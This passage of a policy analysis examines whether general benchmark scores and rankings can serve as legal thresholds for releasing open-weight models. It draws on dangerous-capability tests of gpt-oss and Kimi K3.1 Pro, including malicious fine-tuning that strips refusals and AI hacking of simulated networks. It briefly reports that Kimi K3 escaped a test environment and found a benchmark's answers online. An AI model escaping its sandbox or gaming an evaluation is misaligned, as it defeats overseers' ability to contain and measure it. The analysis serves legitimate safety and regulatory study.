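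It should also record every change to its own procedure. Epoch AI reports that the same models scored significantly higher on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold and other settings. Internet access needs a rule as well. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* allows it but gives an attempt zero if the model looked up the original repair.

Careful checking takes a modest amount of work for a government. Engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, or about ten weeks for one person. The checking has to continue, though, because better models reach tasks that earlier ones could not solve and expose new faults.

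Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail. The trail would list the results of manual reviews, the hidden requirements in the tests and the checks for leakage, and give a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. A public tester could publish most of this without revealing private questions. It could also use fresh questions to retest any model whose score fell within the margin of error of a legal threshold before deciding whether the developer could publish the weights.

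## Two open-weight releases, gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro: general rank and dangerous capability

A law meant to prevent cyberattacks or biological weapons needs a score that rises and falls with those dangers, which even a carefully checked coding score may not do. Two open-weight releases provide evidence on how closely general scores track those dangers. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Both companies tested for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights and explained why they went ahead.

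### OpenAI's release test for gpt-oss

OpenAI based its decision on whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger gpt-oss model to reach the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and on whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

The "High" level is a fixed capability threshold from OpenAI's internal safety policy. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. This definition doesn't specify a score, so OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had to judge whether the test results met it. The comparison with other open models is a relative threshold.

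Because anyone can modify published weights, OpenAI tested modified versions of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology problems with web access and another on hacking challenges, and released neither.

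On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer. The experts scored about 20%, and the fine-tuned version scored higher than they did. A legal threshold applied to the ordinary model's score would have missed this ability.

OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so it used o3 as a stand-in for the threshold. The fine-tuned biology model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the model did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI also got feedback on the study from SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang.

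The comparison with o3 is reasonable evidence, but it does not show how far gpt-oss was from the threshold. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so the threshold lay between o3 and ChatGPT Agent.

Training gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. None of the models could break into the simulated networks without hints. Most of the failures were general ones, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too early.

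To compare gpt-oss with existing models, Wallace and colleagues tested three other open-weight models on biology. On most tests, at least one of them matched or nearly matched gpt-oss without web access. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models, so it probably understated what attackers could already do and overstated what gpt-oss added. But it used simple scaffolding and fairly small training sets, so a better-equipped attacker might have got better results from gpt-oss.

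OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with that of o3, a closed model, so the study could not show whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than existing open models.

### What "no worse than what is available" permits over time

Suppose a regulator allows a release if the model scores no more than 4 points above the best open-weight model on a biology test. Four points is about the lead gpt-oss had over DeepSeek R1-0528. If the best open-weight model scores 40 and experts believe the danger begins at 60, five developers could in turn publish models scoring 44, 48, 52, 56 and 60. All five would comply with the rule, and the last would reach the dangerous level.

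Removing the 4-point allowance would slow this process but not stop it. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several points wide, so a slightly better model could easily score the same as the best one available. The next developer would then compare its model with the slightly better one.

Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend also considering absolute risk, as OpenAI did when it asked about the High level. In the example, a fixed limit just below 60 would stop the fifth release regardless of what other developers had published. The researchers expect that even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues, and say that safe releases would then require new methods, such as ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning.

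### The data Moonshot removed

Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Much of that extra training was reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. Moonshot offered the model as an online service from 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

According to Moonshot's announcement, as described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it this. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

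Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test. Each task concerned a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It passed if it made the program run code of its choice within three attempts. The table gives the results, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

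| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Similarly, OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

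The removal took K3.1 Pro from almost 5 points above DeepSeek's open-weight model to almost 5 points below it. A relative threshold set at DeepSeek's score would therefore have restricted the unfiltered version and allowed the released one, although both solved more than four-fifths of the tasks.

Moonshot used a different relative standard. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, quotes the company as saying it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

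As a legal rule, this standard would only delay the open release of dangerous abilities, because developers could publish weights with any ability, however harmful, once closed models had had it for long enough. Moonshot argues that release should be gradual because defenders also need these tools, for example to check old software that rarely gets a security review. The delay helps only if defenders use it to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tools.

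Moonshot's comparison also doesn't measure how easily someone could train the lost ability back into the released weights. OpenAI's approach would test this by fine-tuning the released model on security data. The unfiltered version's 90.5% gives a rough idea of how much an attacker could recover.

### What outside testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July. They published their results a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot released the model's weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the leading models.

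One of the tests, ExploitBench, covers 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2%. Those models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

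This weakness did not show in Kimi K3's general score. In the same week, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave it 57 points on the Intelligence Index, about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The Decoder noted that Kimi K3 also lagged in mathematics, despite nearly matching the leading models on popular benchmarks.

The opposite happened with K3.1 Pro. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that its hacking ability was level with that of Mythos 5, one of the closed models covered by the US directive in June. AISI tested both on simulated company networks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results:

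| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 attempts succeeded |
| Harder version of the same network | Succeeded once | Came close |
| Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |

The difference between three successes and two could easily be chance. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A legal threshold at 25% would have covered Kimi K3.1 Pro and not Mythos 5, but ten attempts are far too few to justify treating them differently.

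Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the hacking tasks, so the testers had no safeguards to remove. The test networks had no human defenders, and AISI cautions that success on them doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

Mythos 5 came out about four and a half months before K3.1 Pro, which is within AISI's July estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. AISI put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. A rule like Moonshot's, which depends on closed models being ahead, gives defenders less time as the gap shrinks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones during 2027.

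### Kimi K3.1 Pro against the legal thresholds

The next table compares K3.1 Pro with the thresholds in the rules discussed so far. The comparison is as of 8 December 2026, the day AISI published its results, except for the Arena rank, which comes from the list for 16–22 November.

| Measure | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Threshold | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 2 trillion (China's draft) | Yes |
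| Training compute | Not established | 10^25 (EU) | Unknown |
| Training compute | Not established | 10^26 (China's draft and the repealed US rule) | Unknown |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 13th | Top ten (China's draft, if this ranking counts) | No |
| Arena, overall list | 29th | Top ten (China's draft, if this ranking counts) | No |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Not established | Top ten (China's draft, if this ranking counts) | Unknown |
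| Usage on OpenRouter | Not established | Top ten (China's draft, if call volume counts) | Unknown |
| US classified hacking test | No public result | "State of the art" | Exempt, as a Chinese open-weight model |

The parameter count given for K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3's, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of the same model. The parameter threshold is the only one in the table that K3.1 Pro certainly crosses. Kimi K3 crosses it too, although it has far less hacking ability.

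Moonshot's announcement gives no compute figure, as Maier points out. If the model used 50 billion parameters for each token, the usual estimate would put it above the EU threshold after about 33 trillion tokens of training text and at 10^26 after about 333 trillion. The extra reinforcement learning would add to total compute. K3.1 Pro is therefore much more likely to have passed the EU threshold than the 10^26 threshold.

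The result of a rank test depends as much on the date as on the measure. At launch, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked the model 4th of 215, with 55 points on version 4.3.2 of the index. Version 5, released four days later, gave it 46. The model was probably still in the top ten when Moonshot published the weights, because American companies did not release most of the models that overtook it until after that date. On this ranking, the rank test would have applied to the release on 4 November but not to a copy sent to a foreign customer in December, after AISI had shown how capable the model was.

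China's draft could also cover the model through its separate restriction on AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, if officials apply that restriction to general models and not only to specialised tools.

### Usage rankings select different models

Some rules may also depend on how much people use a model. The EU can take a model's reach into account when deciding whether it poses systemic risk, and according to some accounts, China's draft uses global call volume as well as test rankings. In August 2026, Chinese models held six of the top ten places on OpenRouter by usage, and some weeks later they took the first five.

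Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked around tenth on Arena's overall list at the end of August, but by late November no Chinese model was in the top 20. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 was second by usage on OpenRouter in May, although GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index.

Price explains much of the difference. OpenRouter's figures also count only the requests that pass through it. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who run downloaded weights on their own computers don't appear in the figures.

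Because these rankings count tokens, wordy models also rank higher. When Artificial Analysis ran the tests in its index, K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens, while the median for comparable models was 87 million. If both had the same number of customers asking the same questions, K3.1 Pro would appear to be used about 1.7 times as much as the median model.

The EU considers usage because it indicates how many people a fault could affect, but usage is a poor guide to whether a developer should publish weights. An unreleased model has no users, and a closed model limited to a few vetted partners, as Mythos 5 was for a time, would rank low however dangerous it was.

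### How far general scores predict dangerous ability

General ability clearly matters for hacking, because a model that loses track of its work after an hour will not get through a long attack, however much it knows about software flaws. The fine-tuned gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed long tasks badly, and Moonshot saw hacking ability rise along with general post-training. Kimi K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 in tests by the security company Irregular, whose *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it recovered from failed approaches more consistently over long sessions.

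Yet models with similar general scores can differ greatly at hacking, as Kimi K3 and the leading American models did in July. A model with a lower general score can even be better at hacking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored about 32 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 46 for K3.1 Pro, but solved more tasks on Moonshot's hacking test. A rule covering the top ten models on that index would have missed the DeepSeek model by a wide margin.

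General and dangerous-capability scores can also rise by very different amounts. *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher than Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index and almost 48 points higher on Moonshot's hacking test.

These cases are compatible with a strong overall correlation. Suppose the correlation between general scores and hacking scores is 0.9 across many models, and hacking scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. General scores then account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in hacking scores. The part they do not explain has a standard deviation of

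30 × √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 13 points

Two models with the same general score would then typically differ by about 18 points in their hacking scores (13 × √2). If a regulator chose a general threshold because models at that level solve 60% of hacking tasks on average, some of those models would solve fewer than 47% and others more than 73%.

The 81% happens to match Ho and colleagues' figure for the best-covered benchmarks, but theirs is an average over many kinds of test, not an estimate for hacking. A correlation across several years of models can also be misleading, because newer models do better at everything. The models near a legal cut-off are all recent, so the differences that a general score cannot explain matter more there.

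Epoch AI therefore maintains a separate scale for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on that scale, matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The gap is shorter on general measures. Epoch estimated it at about three months in 2025, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives 93 days for K3.1 Pro. The dates and methods differ, but together the figures suggest that open-weight models are usually further behind the best closed models at hacking than a general index indicates.

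A general threshold would therefore be too cautious for most open-weight models. It would have restricted Kimi K3 in July for hacking abilities the model did not have. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is more worrying for a regulator, who would have seen no need to test it based on its general score.

### What tests of specific dangers cost

Running a hacking test is cheap compared with training a model. AISI spent about $42 on each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro. Testers finished the July assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of the model's launch, but the way Moonshot hosted the model meant they could run only some of their usual tests.

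Building the tests takes much more expert time. The Last Ones, the simulated network that AISI and CAISI used in July, has about 20 computers and a planned 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, PhD scientists wrote up laboratory procedures that weren't available online, and 12 experts then took the test so that OpenAI could compare its models with people.

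Testing the worst case costs more still, because the tester must first train the model further, as a skilled attacker would. OpenAI assumed a computing budget in the millions of dollars and used its own best training methods. A government would need the weights before release, a team able to train them further, and secure computers. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online.

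Tests of specific dangers also saturate. According to Irregular, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on its CyScenarioBench test at the end of 2025. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the test network The Last Ones, and by July Kimi K3 had completed it in one of ten attempts. AISI built harder networks, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two models had broken into the hardest one in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it.

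This pattern makes it hard to set a threshold partway up the scale. If one generation of models always fails a test and the next always passes, the test gives no warning that a model is getting close. Scoring each step of an attack can give that warning. In July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. A regulator could see from those figures that open-weight models were catching up, even though they rarely completed the attack.

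A regulator that used a general score to choose which models to test would need a cut-off much lower than tenth place. K3.1 Pro ranked 13th on the Artificial Analysis index, and had recently ranked 29th on Arena, when AISI found it level with Mythos 5.
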